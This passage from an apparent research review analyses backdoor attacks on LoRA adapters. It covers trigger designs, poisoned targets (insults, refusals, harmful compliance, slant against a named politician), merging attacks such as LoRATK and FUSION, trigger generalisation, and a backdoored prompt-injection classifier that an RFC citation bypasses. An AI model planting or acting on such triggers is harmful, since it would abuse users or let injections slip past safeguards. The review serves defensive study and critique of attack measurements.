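- VPI, short for virtual prompt injection, opens the prompt with a phrase announcing a particular AI company as the topic.
- Sleeper opens the prompt with a statement of the current year.
- The multi-trigger attack gives each poisoned example one of those three triggers, picked at random.
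- The composite attack puts all three triggers into the same prompt, at separate places.

The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the five types. The averages are recalculated from the individual results because a few of the printed averages are wrong. The largest error is in the refusal rate for Llama-2-7B, which is printed as 92.09% in the main results but should be 84.09%.

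| Model | Insult, no trigger | Insult, trigger | Refusal, no trigger | Refusal, trigger | Harmful compliance, no trigger | Harmful compliance, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2 | 33 | 1 | 84 | 34 | 84 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 2 | 57 | 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4 | 49 | 0 | 82 | 36 | 84 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1 | 53 | 0 | 85 | 58 | 89 |

### Why the insult was the hardest target

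The insult and the refusal are both fixed sentences, yet the trigger produced the refusal far more reliably. One possible reason is that chat models already have a stock apology and strong training against insulting people. Li and colleagues did not test this. The insult rate also depends heavily on the type of trigger:

| Trigger type | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
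| BadNets | 65% | 74% | 85% | 92% |
| VPI | 14% | 82% | 39% | 73% |
| Sleeper | 5% | 13% | 13% | 9% |
| Multi-trigger | 19% | 28% | 15% | 12% |
| Composite | 63% | 89% | 91% | 80% |

Sleeper's poor result seems to come from the combination of this trigger with this target. Li and colleagues suggest that a year has little distinctive meaning for the model to attach the behaviour to, but that can't be the whole explanation. The same trigger produced the refusal in 93% of cases on Llama-2-13B and harmful compliance in 79% to 93% of cases on the four models, and those rates would be low too if the models couldn't recognise the year.

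The multi-trigger results are similarly puzzling. With the same mixture of three triggers, the insult rate was between 12% and 28%, while the refusal rate was about 90% or higher on every model. If the poisoned set stays the same size, each trigger gets only about a third of the examples, which might explain the low insult rate but not why the refusal rate was so much higher.

These low rates aren't a general limit on what LoRA can learn. Liu and colleagues used the same multi-trigger design on Llama-3.1-8B, mixed the poisoned examples with ordinary task data and trained adapters from scratch. Success averaged 99.7% across the targets, which leaves no room for an insult rate of 15%. They used a newer model and had another language model reword the fixed insult into many versions, and either change could account for some of the difference. (The insult and refusal targets can also survive merging,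 depending on the method.)

False triggers matter more for abuse than for the other targets, because a user will notice an unprompted insult. On Llama-3-8B, the poisoned models insulted the user in 3.9% of answers to prompts without the trigger. At that rate, someone who sends 20 ordinary prompts has a 55% chance of getting at least one insult. Dong and colleagues kept false triggers below 1%, so a careful attacker can do better, but normal use would probably expose several of the benchmark's adapters within a day.

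### How much the trigger adds to harmful compliance

Harmful compliance looks like the most dependable target, since all four models complied with 84% to 90% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. The trigger's effect varied much more between models. It raised compliance by about 80 percentage points on Llama-2-13B but by 31 on Mistral, because the poisoned Mistral models already complied with more than half of the harmful requests without it.

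Mistral complied with 84% of harmful requests before poisoning, so an attacker who wants harmful answers from it gains almost nothing from a trigger. Poisoning even reduced its compliance with untriggered requests to 58%, probably because the training set also teaches refusal. In the example Li and colleagues describe, the set contains equal numbers of harmful requests paired with refusals and harmful requests with the trigger paired with harmful answers. A model with weak safety training can learn to refuse from the untriggered examples. Llama-2-7B's compliance with untriggered requests rose from 21% to 34% after poisoning.

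Some of the baseline figures are less reliable than they appear. The unpoisoned Llama-2 models have rates of 10.53%, 15.79%, 21.05% and 26.32%, which match 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 19. The stated test set of 120 harmful requests can't produce those percentages, so the baselines may come from as few as 19 prompts.

Larger models are not clearly easier to poison in this way. With the BadNets trigger, Llama-2 complied with harmful requests 88% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 91% at 13 billion and 84% at 70 billion. Rates for Sleeper and VPI also peaked at 13 billion. The review *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists among the benchmark's findings an indication that larger models may be more vulnerable to certain backdoors. However, the size trend that Li and colleagues report concerns a different attack, which plants faulty reasoning steps in the prompt and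 involves no adapter.

### What each kind of score counts

All of these rates depend on the rule for what counts as a success. The simplest rule is string matching, which the keyword matching rate uses. According to Liu and colleagues, the benchmark requires an exact match for insults and refusals. But Li and colleagues' published examples of success include answers that insult the user and then carry on with the task. One model, asked for code for a red circle, calls the user stupid and offers code for a blue one. The rule used in practice must therefore be looser, probably requiring only that the target phrase appear somewhere in the answer.

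String matching works well when the attacker wants one particular sentence, but less well as a measure of abuse. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a defence against a backdoor that makes the model declare its hatred, and counts the defence as successful only if the word "hate" no longer appears anywhere in the answer. This is stricter than checking for the whole sentence, but it would still pass a hostile answer such as "I can't stand you", and it would count a harmless answer containing the word "hate" as a failure.

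Even an accurate match needs a check on prompts without the trigger. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) lists untriggered prompts that drew the hateful reply from Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned with LoRA. They include requests to fill in a missing verb and to identify a sentence's type. Some others contain emotional language, such as a reader saying how much they enjoyed a book, but the list is too short and selective to show that emotion is the cause.

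Each harmful request calls for a different answer, so researchers can't detect compliance by searching for a fixed phrase. They often check for a refusal instead. Liu and colleagues call the benchmark's rule "reverse exact match", which apparently means that any answer without a stock refusal counts as compliance. Such a rule would count nonsense as compliance, along with any answer that promises something harmful but delivers something harmless. In one of the successful attacks that Li and colleagues print, the user asks how to cheat in college exams, and the first tip in the model's guide is to understand the material. The rest of that answer may be worse, but the example shows how a refusal check can count ordinary study advice as harmful.

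A refusal can be just as superficial. When asked the same question without the trigger, the model declines to explain insider trading, although the question did not mention it. The refusal check counts this as correct behaviour, but the model seems to have produced a memorised refusal to a different request.

Having a second language model judge the answers can fix some of these mistakes, because it can check whether an answer would really help someone do harm. But the result depends on the judge and its instructions. A lenient judge may label vague advice as harmful, or miss a dangerous detail in a polite answer. A newer version of a judge may also rate the same answers differently from the older one, so rates from different judges aren't directly comparable. Researchers usually address these problems by having people rate a sample of the same answers and reporting how often those ratings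 match the judge's.

### Toxic language measured by a classifier

A toxicity classifier is a smaller model trained on comments that people have labelled as abusive or acceptable. It estimates the probability that a text is toxic, so it can detect abusive wording that the attacker never specified.

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models*, studied a trigger for free-form abuse. They trained GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on paragraphs from books, using regular fine-tuning rather than LoRA. In 3% of the samples, they inserted a three-word trigger near the start and replaced a later sentence with a severely toxic online comment. Because the comments varied, the model had to learn a style of abuse, which is closer to most people's idea of toxic text than a single fixed insult.

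The average toxicity of the model's output was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it. Lamparth and Reuel call the first number the attack success rate, but it is the average probability of toxicity assigned by a classifier, not the share of answers that were toxic. An average of 0.29 could come from a model with about 30 in every 100 answers scored near 1 and the rest near 0, or from a model whose answers all score 0.29. If a score above 0.5 counts as toxic, the attack succeeds about 30% of the time on the first model and never on the second. The 0.29 therefore can't be compared directly with the benchmark's 33% or 57% to judge how strong the attacks were.

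Most of their paper is about where in the model the trigger's effect arises. They replaced the output of one module at a time with its average, which removes the module's prompt-specific contribution. The backdoor usually weakened most when they did this to early feed-forward modules. Averaging out two of these modules together cut toxicity from 0.29 to 0.12, while replacing the same two with rank-2 matrices brought it back up to 0.19. A very small linear correction can therefore produce part of the switch to abusive language, which fits with the low-rank structure of a LoRA adapter.

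Lamparth and Reuel also found that freezing a single feed-forward module during poisoned training reduced toxicity to between 0.12 and 0.14. They suggested that LoRA applied only to attention should therefore resist backdoors better than regular fine-tuning. But when Liu and colleagues later trained adapters from scratch on only two of the attention matrices, the attack succeeded 100% of the time. The targets were different and the base model was far larger, so the comparison isn't exact, but leaving the feed-forward modules unchanged doesn't guarantee safety.

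Li and colleagues also scored toxicity with a classifier, but their toxicity experiment used activation steering instead of LoRA. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it runs, so the attacker must control the running model, and no word in the prompt triggers the behaviour. They gave the models prompts about 13 minority groups and scored the answers with HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language. The share of toxic answers rose from 17% to 83% on Llama-2-7B and from 45% to 99% on Vicuna-7B.

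The baseline matters for Llama-3-8B because the classifier rated 58% of its answers toxic without any attack, compared with 77% under attack. Despite its safety training, the model may really have continued more than half of these prompts with something hateful, or the classifier may have reacted more to the subject of the text than to what the model said about it. Although the average rose, the attack lowered the toxic share for two groups, from 66% to 34% for Native Americans and from 66% to 58% for Muslims.

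Researchers have also trained many adapters specifically on toxic data. For *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) assembled 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters, covering LoRA and several variants, to train and test a detector. Most of their datasets involve ordinary tasks such as classifying film reviews, but two are instruction sets with "toxic backdoors" in their names. *Z-PEFT* (2026), another detection paper, uses the same two sets. This makes toxic adapters a standard test case for detectors, but a detector's accuracy on them doesn't measure how abusive the adapters' answers are.

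### Slant about a named person

Slanted text is probably the most useful of the three to someone with a political or commercial motive, but there is less evidence that triggers can produce it. The idea behind VPI came from work by Yan and colleagues on topics as triggers. As Li and colleagues describe it, the model turns negative when the conversation is about a particular subject, such as OpenAI, so the user doesn't need to type a special phrase. The benchmark's VPI attack instead puts a fixed phrase before unrelated requests, including one about commas, and the model responds with the standard insult. Its success rates therefore don't measure how well a topic trigger produces slanted text.

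Liu and colleagues warn of a hypothetical adapter that would make a model smear a political candidate whenever a user mentions the candidate's name, while still answering other questions well. They illustrate the idea with a poisoned model that, when asked about Joe Biden's favourite sushi, replies that he has no discernible taste in any area of life. Their main experiments, however, use the insult, refusal and harmful-compliance targets from the benchmark.

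Slant is also the hardest kind of output to score. It has no fixed phrase to match and usually no refusal to look for. A toxicity classifier may miss a damaging claim if it is worded politely, and a sentiment score will treat accurate criticism of a politician the same as a smear. A fair test has to compare the poisoned model with a similar model that lacks the slant, using the same questions about the same person. It should also include questions about comparable people, to check whether the model has become more negative about everyone. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a suitable comparison model for each of their backdoors, using the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. They built these models to test detectors, but the same design would help separate planted slant from slant the model already had.

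## One poisoned adapter merged into many useful ones: LoRATK

Liu and colleagues claim that with their merging attack, LoRATK, an attacker can train one trigger-only adapter and use it to poison many published ones. Each merged adapter is supposed to keep both its useful skill and the trigger. FUSION achieved this with general chat models but did much worse with narrow specialists, so specialists are the harder test for LoRATK.

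### Four ways to add a trigger to a useful adapter

Liu and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used task adapters for eight commonsense-reasoning tests (which share one training set), for medical exam questions and for short programming problems. The target outputs were the insult, the refusal and the harmful compliance from the BackdoorLLM benchmark. They compared these recipes:

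- In mixed training, the attacker trains a new adapter on the task data and the trigger data together.
- In second-stage fine-tuning, the attacker takes a published adapter and continues its training on the trigger data.
- In plain merging, the attacker trains a trigger-only adapter that changes the same matrices as the published adapter, then adds the two.
- In feed-forward-only merging, the trigger-only adapter changes just the feed-forward modules, so the attacker can combine one file with any published adapter.

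The table shows percentages for the commonsense tests with the multi-trigger design, averaged over the three targets and over five choices of which matrices the task adapter changes.

| Recipe | New training for each task adapter | Task score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | – | 70.4 | – |
| Clean task adapter | – | 87.5 | – |
| Mixed training | on task and trigger data | 87.4 | 99.7 |
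| Second-stage fine-tuning | on trigger data | 41.3 | 99.8 |
| Plain merging | none, if the matrices match | 85.9 | 55.3 |
| Feed-forward-only merging | none | 84.8 | 95.8 |

Mixed training gives the best result here, but the attacker needs the task data and must retrain for every speciality. Feed-forward-only merging requires neither, and the merged adapter keeps about 84% of the clean adapter's improvement over the base model. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment once, so a difference of one or two points may be due to chance.

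The 41.3 for second-stage fine-tuning is an average of very different results. The task score was 85.9 when the target was harmful compliance, 26.6 for the insult and 11.4 for the refusal. In some cases the model got no multiple-choice questions right, which is far worse than guessing. It had probably started to insult or refuse users who never typed the trigger, though the paper doesn't report how often. The same recipe did much less damage on Mistral-7B, where the task score stayed at 85.1.

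Every recipe did worse on programming. The clean adapter solved 43.7% of the problems. Feed-forward-only merging lowered that to 34.9%, a loss of about a fifth, and mixed training lowered it to 16.9%. Liu and colleagues don't give the base model's programming score, so it's unclear whether the merged adapter would still be better than none.

### Where the trigger sits

Liu and colleagues chose the feed-forward modules based on a removal test. They trained an adapter to insult the user when the trigger appeared and let it change five parts of each layer: the feed-forward module and four attention matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens count, the value matrix determines what those tokens contribute, and the output matrix writes the result back into the model's running representation.

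They then deleted the adapter's corrections to between one and four of these parts, in all 30 possible combinations. The trigger still worked 100% of the time in the 15 combinations that kept the feed-forward part, even when nothing else was left, and 0% of the time in the 15 that deleted it.

The first version of this research, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), had a less clear-cut result. It added a trigger to a Llama-2-7B adapter for maths problems, using poisoned data equal to 1% to 2% of the original training set. One version of the adapter mentioned Amazon when asked about OpenAI. Another was negative about Joe Biden, and GPT-3.5 rated how positive its answers were from 0 to 100.

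| Part removed | Answers mentioning Amazon | Positivity about Biden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 31.8 |
| Query | 95% | 32.6 |
| Key | 90% | 29.7 |
| Value | 75% | 63.3 |
| Output | 82.5% | 58.7 |
| Feed-forward | 35% | 68.7 |
| Clean adapter, for comparison | 0% | 76.2 |

Removing the feed-forward part had the largest effect on both triggers and didn't lower the adapter's maths score. But 35% of the answers still mentioned Amazon, so the other parts also contributed to that trigger. The slant against Biden was more spread out across the adapter: removing the feed-forward part reversed 83% of the drop in positivity, and removing only the value part, which belongs to attention, reversed 71%. The paper describes the effect of the attention parts as much smaller, which fits the Amazon trigger better than the Biden one.

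The Amazon percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests the test had only 40 questions. If so, the rise to 95% after removing the query part comes from a single extra answer. Still, these are some of the few measurements of a trigger that slants answers about a named person, and the shift from 76 to 32 is large.

The two tests show where training put the trigger when it could change every module. A trigger doesn't have to sit in the feed-forward modules, because adapters that change only two attention matrices can also learn one well. The trigger may have ended up in the feed-forward modules because their matrices are the largest in each layer and account for most of a full adapter's parameters.

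### Adding two adapters without mixing them up

After the 2024 removal test, Liu and colleagues merged a trigger-only adapter with the clean maths adapter. The merged adapter mentioned Amazon in 90% of the relevant answers, almost as often as one trained directly. It was less effective at slanting answers about Biden, lowering positivity from 76.2 to 51.3, a little over half the drop from direct training.

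Their formula for this merge may explain some of the loss. It adds the small matrices before multiplying them, which introduces untrained cross terms. FUSION avoids these terms by adding the products instead. In 2025, Liu and colleagues avoided them by stacking the matrices. If A consists of the rows of the task adapter's A₁ followed by the rows of the trigger adapter's A₂, and B is built the same way from B₁ and B₂, then AᵀB equals A₁ᵀB₁ + A₂ᵀB₂.

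If the task adapter changes only attention, feed-forward-only merging leaves no matrix with two corrections, so merging just means putting both sets of weights in one file. The two adapters can still interfere while the model runs, because each layer passes its attention output to its feed-forward module.

A user can also introduce a trigger by accident when merging adapters to combine their skills. In the 2024 version, merging weakened the trigger but was far from removing it. The poisoned maths adapter still produced Amazon in 80% of cases after being merged with a clean programming adapter, and the rate was 55% when a poisoned programming adapter was merged with a clean maths adapter.

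### A fixed insult merges badly

The trigger-only adapters learned the benchmark's fixed insult and fixed apology almost perfectly, but plain merging nearly eliminated this behavior. Liu and colleagues then had the language model DeepSeek-R1 write a different insult or refusal for each example, for less than a dollar in total. The table compares the results on Llama, in percent.

| Target output | Wording | Plain merging: task | Plain merging: success | FUSION: task | FUSION: success |
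|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | fixed | 73.7 | 0.6 | 79.3 | 23.3 |
| Insult | varied | 81.8 | 27.6 | 85.8 | 87.0 |
| Refusal | fixed | 84.1 | 7.2 | 80.7 | 36.5 |
| Refusal | varied | 84.5 | 41.5 | 76.0 | 91.9 |
| Harmful compliance | varied | 86.0 | 98.0 | 85.5 | 96.2 |

Varied wording raised the success rate in all four comparisons and the task score in three. Liu and colleagues suggest that a constant answer merges badly because language models rarely train on one. Another possibility is that a model learns a single sentence so quickly that training soon stops changing the weights. The resulting correction would work on its own but be too weak to work when merged with a task adapter. They tested neither explanation.

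Some of the improvement may come from the scoring. DeepSeek-R1 had to use at least one word from a list in every insult, and the success test probably accepts any word on that list, which would be easier for a model to produce than one exact phrase. Fixed text can also survive merging, as the target sentence in the original FUSION experiments mostly did. However, Dong and colleagues trained on that sentence alone, which may have strengthened its link to the trigger.

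Even with varied wording, the result depends heavily on which matrices the task adapter changes. For each set of matrices, the next table shows how often the trigger produced an insult on Llama with the multi-trigger design, and how many shared Llama-3.1-8B adapters changed that set as of May 2025.

| Parts the task adapter changes | Shared adapters | Plain merging | FUSION | Feed-forward-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
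| Query, value | 138 | 11% | 92.5% | 93.5% |
| Query, key | not in the top four | 1% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Query, key, value | 48 | 4.5% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| All of attention | 45 | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 558 | 42% | 42% | 89.5% |

Plain merging's success rate rises from 4.5% to 96% when both adapters also change attention's output matrix. Liu and colleagues don't explain the jump. The output matrix, like the feed-forward module, writes directly into the running representation, so it may substitute well for that module when the trigger adapter can't use it. The insult survived feed-forward-only merging at least 88.5% of the time in every layout, which is the strongest evidence that the LoRATK recipe can spread abusive text.

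### The comparison with FUSION

Liu and colleagues argue that FUSION can't reliably keep both the skill and the trigger. On commonsense tests with Llama, FUSION's average task score is 80.9, against 84.8 for feed-forward-only merging. But most of that gap comes from one of the 15 combinations of target and layout, the refusal target with a task adapter that changes only query and key. FUSION scores 11.1 there, and feed-forward-only merging also does badly, at 57.6. Without that combination, the averages are 85.9 for FUSION and 86.8 for feed-forward-only merging.

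Users would almost never encounter this case, because 789 of the 796 LoRA adapters that Liu and colleagues counted for Llama-3.1-8B have one of the other four layouts. Weighting the results by those counts gives FUSION a task score of 87.0 and an attack success rate of 72%, compared with 87.1 and 95% for feed-forward-only merging. On typical Llama adapters, FUSION therefore keeps the task skill but loses some of the trigger's effect.

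That gap in attack success comes from the full layout, which changes both attention and feed-forward modules. The comparison is uneven because Liu and colleagues gave the feed-forward adapter extra weight in those merges but gave FUSION none. In a separate test, the same extra weight raised plain merging's attack success from 45% to 73% but cut the task score from 86.5 to 74.5. With that weight, FUSION might also have kept more of its triggers, but with a lower task score.

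The experiment also probably didn't test FUSION as Dong and colleagues designed it. In the full layout on Llama, FUSION and plain merging have identical results to two decimal places on all eight tests for all three targets. Adapters trained with different loss functions are unlikely to match that closely, so the FUSION results probably come from an ordinary trigger adapter that changes every module, trained without the target-only loss that makes an adapter over-poisoned. If so, the comparison is about which modules should carry the trigger and provides little evidence about over-poisoning.

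On Mistral, FUSION often does better. The table shows task score / attack success with the multi-trigger design. Three-part merging is a LoRATK variant that takes the feed-forward part from one trigger adapter and uses another trigger adapter to fill in the attention matrices that the task adapter doesn't modify. This prevents a filter from identifying the merged file by an unusual layout.

| Base model and task | Clean adapter | FUSION | Feed-forward-only | Three-part |
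|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, commonsense | 87.5 | 80.9 / 89.5 | 84.8 / 95.8 | 84.7 / 95.8 |
| Llama, medical | 65.0 | 60.9 / 98.9 | 62.7 / 98.0 | 62.5 / 98.1 |
| Llama, programming | 43.7 | 27.4 / 99.6 | 34.9 / 99.6 | 34.0 / 99.6 |
| Mistral, commonsense | 86.2 | 85.4 / 68.6 | 80.5 / 82.4 | 85.5 / 70.5 |
| Mistral, medical | 60.0 | 56.8 / 97.9 | 42.2 / 99.0 | 54.5 / 99.3 |
| Mistral, programming | 34.3 | 29.1 / 99.6 | 14.5 / 98.9 | 24.6 / 99.3 |

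Feed-forward-only merging did very well on Llama, but it cuts the Mistral programming adapter's score by more than half. FUSION preserves most of that score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method underperforms FUSION in some settings and may be sensitive to the model family.

Mistral's commonsense adapters also resisted the attack in the full layout, where average success was between 33% and 37% for every merging recipe. An average of one third would result if harmful compliance always succeeded and the insult and refusal never did, though the paper doesn't report the separate rates. The trigger survived most medical and programming merges in the same layout. The commonsense adapter may have outweighed the trigger because it had much more training data. This failure is important because 555 of 896 shared adapters for an earlier Mistral version had this layout.

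Liu and colleagues added Qwen2.5-14B to settle the matter. Both of their results tables are captioned as programming, but they write that the gap between the methods is large in programming and small in medical questions, so the table where FUSION and three-part merging tie at 71.5 must be the medical one. In programming, three-part merging scores 53.1 and FUSION 38.1. The trigger worked about 97% to 98% of the time in all these tests.

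Another set of Qwen programming results is hard to reconcile with the main claim. Feed-forward-only merging succeeded only about 1% of the time in four of the five layouts, and the paper doesn't explain why. At least one of those figures looks like a mistake. When the task adapter changes all of attention, three-part merging and feed-forward-only merging combine the same pieces and have the same task score of 55.07. Yet the paper lists 98.99% success for three-part merging and 1.17% for feed-forward-only merging. Until someone repeats this test, the Qwen results aren't good evidence for or against the feed-forward-only recipe.

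The experiment closest to ordinary hobby use clearly favours LoRATK. An adapter that imitates Sheldon Cooper, a character from *The Big Bang Theory*, scored 26.8 for role-play when clean, 26.2 after LoRATK's feed-forward-only merging and 6.1 after FUSION. The trigger worked 96.4% of the time with LoRATK and 100% with FUSION. A fan would notice that the FUSION version had stopped sounding like Sheldon, but probably wouldn't notice a change in the LoRATK version. The experiment covers one character on one base model, so it's weak evidence about role-play adapters in general.

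### A rerun on smaller, newer models

In May 2026, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reported repeating feed-forward-only merging on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, with harmful compliance as the target. The researchers trained the feed-forward adapter first on the commonsense data and then on the trigger data, whereas the original adapter was trained on trigger data alone. This makes the test easier for the attacker, because the adapter already suits the task before the merge.

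They counted refusals on 99 harmful prompts before and after merging.

| Base model | Trigger design | Refusals before | Refusals after | Reported attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | composite | 99.0% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | multi-trigger | 98.0% | 10.1% | 89.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | composite | 2.0% | 5.1% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | multi-trigger | 0.0% | 4.0% | 96.0% |

The Qwen result shows that merging can remove nearly all of a model's refusals. The Llama result has a higher success rate but is weak evidence about the attack, because that model hardly refused anything before the merge and refused slightly more often afterwards. The survey attributes the low starting rate to the model's weak safety training, but Llama-3.2-3B refused 74% to 82% of harmful requests in other experiments in the same survey. The commonsense task adapter may have already removed the refusals,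 or these 99 prompts may have been easier to comply with.

Even for Qwen, the survey doesn't report how often the merged model refuses harmful requests without the trigger. If it still refuses 98% of them, the merge has added a hidden trigger, but if it refuses only 10%, the merge has just broken the model's safety training, which anyone who tests a few harmful prompts would notice. The second is realistic, because elsewhere in the survey, fine-tuning the same Qwen model on ten harmless questions and answers cut its refusals from 100% to 22%.

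The same doubt applies to the harmful-compliance results that Liu and colleagues published in 2025. They score any answer without a refusal as a success and don't report how often the model refused before the merge. Since harmful compliance makes up a third of each average, it may inflate all of them. On Llama's commonsense tests, the average attack success for just the insult and the refusal is 33% for plain merging, 85% for FUSION and 95% for feed-forward-only merging. The ranking stays the same, but the figure for plain merging is well below the published 55%.

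## How exact the trigger is: near misses and false alarms

Most of the attack success rates so far were measured on prompts that contain the trigger in the attacker's own wording, and most of the false trigger rates on prompts unrelated to it. Many real prompts fall in between. Someone may reword the trigger, in which case the attack can fail, or write something innocent that resembles it, which can produce the target output by accident.

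A trigger that fails when reworded still works for someone who uses it as a password, because they can copy it letter for letter. But an attacker who waits for strangers to ask for more detail misses everyone who phrases the request differently. False triggers reach more people but also attract attention, and Dong and colleagues point out that an operator can simply unload an adapter once users report strange answers.

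A loose trigger is more dangerous to users than an exact one because more of their ordinary prompts will set it off. An exact trigger can still confuse a user who gets an odd answer, rephrases the question, gets a normal answer and assumes the first was chance. Loose triggers are easier for investigators to find, since any prompt close to the trigger will set it off, whereas thousands of test prompts can miss an exact one.

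### Twenty ways to ask for more

Dong and colleagues tested rewordings of the trigger on a FUSION adapter for Vicuna-7B with an injection ratio of 0.1. The original trigger, "Please tell me more about that", was placed after the user's question and worked about 90% of the time. GPT-3.5 wrote 20 alternatives that people might plausibly type. The table shows each one's keyword matching rate and how many of the trigger's six words it keeps.

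| Rewording | Words kept | Keyword rate |
|---|---|---|
| Please share more about that. | 4 | 95% |
| Please explain more about that. | 4 | 95% |
| Please tell me more. | 4 | 94% |
| Please provide more details on that. | 3 | 86% |
| I'd like to know more about that. | 3 | 82% |
| Please share more details on that. | 3 | 81% |
| Please go into more detail on that. | 3 | 79% |
| Please explain that further. | 2 | 77% |
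| Please provide more information. | 2 | 72% |
| Please expand on that. | 2 | 71% |
| Could you tell me more about it? | 4 | 67% |
| Please go into more detail. | 2 | 58% |
| Could you delve deeper into that? | 1 | 52% |
| I'd love to hear more. | 1 | 48% |
| I'm curious, can you explain further? | 0 | 48% |
| Can you elaborate on that? | 1 | 45% |
| Can you expand on that? | 1 | 45% |
| Could you give me more details? | 2 | 38% |
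| I'd appreciate more details. | 1 | 28% |
| Can you give me a bit more insight? | 2 | 6% |

The ten rewordings that start with "Please" average 81%, and the other ten average 46%. Three of the other ten are statements, although Dong and colleagues describe the whole group as questions. The seven questions average 43%, and the three statements average 53%.

Shared words explain part of the pattern. Rewordings that keep three or four of the trigger's words work 85% of the time on average, while those that keep two or fewer work 49% of the time. The form of the request also matters. "Please expand on that" works 71% of the time, but "Can you expand on that?", which means the same thing, works only 45% of the time. No single word is essential. "I'd like to know more about that" works 82% of the time without "please", and a rewording that shares no words with the trigger still works 48% of the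 time. The adapter seems to have learned something about the meaning of the request as well as its wording.

These results come from one adapter, and a different training run might rank the phrases differently. The averages also count every phrase equally, although people surely use some far more than others. If most users write "Can you elaborate on that?", the attacker should expect a rate closer to 45% than 81%, which would still be more than enough for a phishing link on a popular adapter.

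Dong and colleagues present the high rates as robustness, as an attacker would. To a user, all 20 phrases are innocent, and a phishing link after any of them is a false alarm. Whether the link counts as a success or an error therefore depends on what the attacker intended. The 2023 attacks' false trigger rates of under 1% don't conflict with the table, because those attacks weren't tested for near misses.

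The software-agent test also left out near misses. None of its 100 unrelated commands set off the download, but requests to install some other program would have been the most informative, because they are close to the trigger and should still not cause the download.

### One RFC citation or any RFC citation

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (a preprint from May 2026) tests near misses more systematically. Its adapter turns Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, into a classifier for prompt injections, which are texts written to give a language model unauthorised instructions. The classifier answers either "injection" or "benign". The trigger is a short phrase at the start of the prompt that begins with "per" and cites one specific section of one RFC. RFCs (Requests for Comments) are the numbered documents that define many internet standards. When the trigger is present,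 the classifier is meant to label an injection "benign".

After training, the researcher put 42 different phrases in front of the injections in the test set and counted how often the classifier called them benign. Some phrases cited other RFCs. Others kept the format but cited other technical authorities: ISO and NIST, which publish standards; OWASP, which publishes security guidance; and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. The researcher then repeated the experiment with the same trigger on Llama 3.2 1B. The Llama column in the table averages the two adapters in which the attack worked well. It leaves out a third adapter, which reached only about 30% even with the exact trigger.

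| Phrase before the prompt | Qwen, 25 poisoned examples | Qwen, 50 poisoned examples | Llama, 25 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Trigger with changed case, spacing or punctuation | 98% | 100% | 72% |
| Different RFC citation, with section | 92% | 96% | 24% |
| RFC citation without section | 81% | 90% | 25% |
| Section number alone | 3% | 5% | 25% |
| ISO, OWASP, CWE or NIST, with section | 20% | 17% | 46% |
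| The same authorities, without section | 16% | 18% | 57% |
| Legal citation | 3% | 5% | 47% |
| Random rare phrase | 3% | 3% | 21% |
| Claim of authority | 1% | 1% | 5% |

The Qwen adapter appears to respond almost entirely to the token "RFC" followed by a number, a narrower rule than the researcher had expected it to learn, such as "a technical authority followed by a section number". Leaving out the section barely weakens the attack, and adding a section to an ISO or NIST citation doesn't help trigger the backdoor. The attacker can therefore use almost any RFC as the trigger. An investigator who tries a range of technical citations but no RFCs could easily miss the backdoor.

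The trigger isn't perfectly exact, though. Injections using the other technical authorities worked 16% to 20% of the time, compared with 1% to 5% for unrelated phrases and none for a clean adapter. These authorities are poor triggers, but the preprint's claim that the backdoor doesn't transfer to them is a little too strong.

With fewer poisoned examples, the Qwen adapter responded more selectively to the trained phrase. At 20 examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time, and other RFC citations with a section worked 26% of the time. The preprint suggests that the model first memorises the phrase and later learns the simpler RFC rule. That may be right, but each figure comes from a single adapter, and the change isn't steady. Other RFCs were 64% as effective as the exact trigger at 15 examples, 49% at 20 and 92% at 25.

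### The same trigger, a different rule

The Llama adapters learned to respond to the word "per" instead. In the two that worked, phrases beginning with a lower-case "per" succeeded 96% and 89% of the time, whatever they cited, compared with 10% and 6% for phrases that didn't begin with those letters. Capitalising the word almost disabled the trigger. One random control phrase began with "perfunctory" and succeeded 90% and 85% of the time, probably because Llama's first token for that word is "per".

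Every poisoned example starts with the same phrase, so the rules "the whole phrase", "any RFC" and "starts with per" all fit those examples equally well. The clean examples could rule out "starts with per" only if enough of them began with "per". Which of the fitting rules the model learns seems to depend on the base model, so an attacker who only contributes data can't know in advance how exact the trigger will be.

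On Llama, people could set off the trigger by accident. "Per" is a common word in business writing, and many emails begin with "Per my last message" or "Per our agreement", though the capital letter might prevent some of them from activating it. The tests put every phrase at the start of the prompt, so they don't show whether "miles per hour" in the middle of a sentence would have the same effect.

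The preprint also tested a second trigger on Qwen, a longer phrase in ordinary English claiming that an administrator had authorised an override. It worked 79% of the time on average with 25 poisoned examples. This time the adapter relied on several words together. It still responded when the verb or ending was different, but not when the case changed, and none of the other categories of phrase set it off. Whether similar phrases also set off an adapter therefore depends on the trigger phrase as well as the model. The preprint's behavioural detector, which tries many phrases and looks for unusual results, has the most trouble with this kind of trigger.

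### Why a classifier may be looser than a text generator

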